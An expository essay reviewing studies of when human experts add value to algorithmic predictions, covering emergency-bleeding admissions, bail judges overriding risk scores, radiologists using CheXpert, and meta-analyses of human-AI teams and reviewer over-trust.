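By 1954, about 20 studies had compared formulas with clinicians' predictions, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well. Later reviews of many more studies reached the same conclusion. In one early study of psychiatric patients who received shock therapy, a formula clearly beat the hospital's staff, but some of the "facts" it used were vague impressions of the kind the staff formed. People may therefore be better at noticing relevant facts than at combining them into a prediction.

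### Testing for knowledge outside the record

An expert who predicts less accurately than a formula may still know something that would improve it, as Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) explain in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Suppose a patient's risk depends partly on test results and partly on something the patient tells the doctor. A formula that uses only the test results may predict better overall than the doctor because it weighs them more precisely. What the patient told the doctor could still improve the formula's predictions.

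Their test for such knowledge pairs cases whose records are identical or as similar as possible. A computer tosses a virtual coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then counts the errors across all pairs. It repeats this many times. If the expert knew only what was in the records, they had no basis for telling the two cases in a pair apart, so a swap should remove errors as often as it adds them. If the real predictions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the expert was probably using something outside the records.

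Suppose a doctor sees ten pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have identical records. In each pair, the doctor admits one patient and sends the other home, and only one of the two turns out to need hospital care. (Pairs in which the doctor treated both alike, or both had the same outcome, can be ignored because swapping the doctor's two decisions would not change the number of errors.) A doctor who was guessing would admit the right patient in about five pairs. The chance of getting at least nine right by guessing is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, so a doctor who did that very probably knew something that was not in the records.

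Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can estimate the risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days.

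| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have produced more correct decisions than the doctors made, while missing hardly any more patients who needed care. Yet the doctors also passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the two decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the right patient. They evidently had useful information that the score leaves out. For example, they may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding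 more likely.

This is good evidence that the nine facts are incomplete, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit. A patient can easily tell a nurse about blood thinners, and the nurse can write it down. A model given the patient's whole file might already have this information. The test is hard to apply to such a model, because almost no two patients have the same file.

The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in a hospital bed is more likely to get an urgent procedure than the same patient at home, so admitting someone could make the admission look justified. Other specialists usually decided on the procedures, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

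### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant can go free until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in one large city. For each defendant, the judge received scores for the risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, along with an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. Judges could overrule the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. By law, they could consider only the risk of such misconduct, so the researchers had a clear standard for evaluating their decisions.

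A judge may overrule the algorithm just because she is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants. To do this, they had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Cases went to judges roughly at random, so the researchers compared misconduct across stricter and more lenient judges and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone.

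They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised the share of released defendants who committed misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although the plausible range is from about 40% to nearly all. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. If that estimate is right, the people judges detained were less risky on average than the people they released.

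The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues and had about as much experience, though they were less likely to have been police officers. They seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicted judges' decisions from only the facts available to the original one. The strong judges did better than this imitation of them, so the extra information they used helped. The weak judges did worse than their imitation because it left out their inconsistencies, much as a chess model can beat the players it learned from by leaving out their random mistakes.

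Some of these inconsistencies had nothing to do with the defendant. Weak judges became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Alur and colleagues cite a clearer example, in which judges gave young offenders longer sentences after a university football team lost unexpectedly. In a survey about when they demanded money for bail, weak judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while strong judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

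Almost all of the useful information could be recorded. These judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report might mention that the defendant was homeless, or include an officer's note about mental illness, but the algorithm did not use these details. The best judges were therefore using information missing from the algorithm's inputs, and a better algorithm could probably use some of it too.

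The comparison depends on the estimates for detained defendants and on judges trying to prevent misconduct. When the researchers weighted each offence by the harm it does, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Other studies they cite have mixed results. Hiring managers who often overrode guidance from an algorithm or experts made worse hires. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know better when the guidelines don't fit.

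### Radiologists and the patient's history

A radiologist who sees a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray has to decide whether it is fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, and the lack of one makes cancer more likely, but an X-ray can't show a cough. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how much such background information adds.

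The researchers asked 227 radiologists to judge X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with predictions from an AI model called CheXpert, or with both the history and the predictions. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert, a 2019 model, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays with no other information about the patients. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

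CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but their judgement could still have improved on its predictions. Access to the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%, and the best combination of a typical radiologist's judgement and CheXpert's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw CheXpert's predictions, their answers moved towards them but did not become more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when CheXpert gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain.

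More information can't make someone worse on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes. The researchers looked for these mistakes with a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form, it is

log-odds with AI = d × (log-odds without AI) + b × (evidence from the AI)

where the odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who reasons correctly has b = d = 1, and counts as evidence only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was smaller than d). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

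Suppose half of all patients have some condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI has detected the same shadow and also gives 80%. If the radiologist treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds, gets 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. But the AI's estimate adds no new information, so the right answer is still 80%.

Giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely have the two work together.

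The specialists who set the standard had seen the patients' histories, which may have favoured radiologists who had also seen them. The histories were written down, but CheXpert's developers did not train it on such material, which is hard to obtain because someone has to remove the details that identify patients. A newer model that reads notes as well as images might therefore gain less from a radiologist.

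### Are people and AI better together?

Bail and radiology might be unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

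The table shows the difference from the better of the two in standard deviations, so that results measured on different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiments | People and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
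| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified birds in pictures correctly 81% of the time and an AI system 73% of the time. Together, they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the AI 73%, but together they got only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

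The people in these experiments judged the same pictures and reviews as the AI, so they probably succeeded with birds because they and the AI made different mistakes, not because they knew extra facts. People can therefore improve on a model even when the data lack nothing, so a successful partnership alone is not evidence of a gap in the data.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI different parts of the work in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

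All of these experiments predate current frontier models. In more recent studies, people did better at supplying context than at checking answers. One-sentence hints and files picked by an expert both helped agents using 2026 models, but novices in the 2025 laboratory trial often missed a model's mistakes.

### When is human review worth having?

A reviewer needs relevant information that the model lacks, but she also has to learn how far to trust the model, which requires finding out how her decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's study and found that most of the experiments neglected this learning, for example by not telling participants whether they had been right. Experiments that did tell them had somewhat better results. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with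 a gain from working together when participants also got feedback, and with a loss when they did not, perhaps because they then had no way to learn which explanations to believe. This evidence is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways.

Many jobs give one-sided feedback. A judge may hear that someone she released has committed a crime, but she never finds out whether someone she detained would have behaved well. Experience can therefore make her more cautious without making her more accurate. This may help explain why experienced judges did no better than others in the bail study.

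Reviewers also need to know when to leave a decision to the model. One solution is to assign each case to the model or a person based on the model's confidence. Suppose a model is confident in 70% of cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only 60% of the rest. A person is right 80% of the time in both groups. The model alone gets 84.5% of all cases right. If the person handles the other 30%, where the model is unsure, the total rises to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 90.5%.

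This arrangement works well for ambiguous cases but would miss Meehl's broken leg. The formula gives a 90% probability that the professor will go to the cinema because it has no data on his leg, so nobody would review the prediction. The same problem arises when a phrase has become an insult but a filter still scores it as harmless with high confidence. An organisation also needs to let people step in when they know something unusual, even if the model's confidence score is high.

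A rule could require reviewers to name the fact behind each override. Others could then check the fact, and developers could add it to the record if it kept coming up. This would discourage overrides based on irrelevant impressions, but it would also exclude good judgement that a reviewer can't explain. Alur's test can check such judgement because it needs only the reviewer's predictions and the outcomes. If she can reliably tell apart cases with identical records, she is using information that the model doesn't have, even if she can't say what it is.

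### Reviewers can be out of date or too trusting

People's knowledge also becomes outdated, as Collins found after losing touch with the physicists. A doctor who trained 20 years ago could overrule a model that has correctly learned a newer guideline. Developers can test a model's knowledge month by month, but few employers test their reviewers this way. Reviewers may not notice that their field has changed.

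Reviewers may also accept a model's answers too readily. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

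Reviewers' habits can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The data covered more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all of them.

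The radiologists may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. They were busier, since each read nearly twice as many scans per month. Patient deaths did not change, but deaths are too rough a measure to reveal most missed or false diagnoses. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often the AI was right when radiologists rejected its output in the first year but would have accepted it in the second.

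Even a careful reviewer has a harder job as models improve. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of them. She improves the overall result only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 25 of the 950 correct answers, or about 2.6%. If a better model makes only ten mistakes and she again catches half, she must wrongly overturn fewer than five of the 990 correct answers, or about 0.5%, even if she knows just as much as before that the model doesn't.
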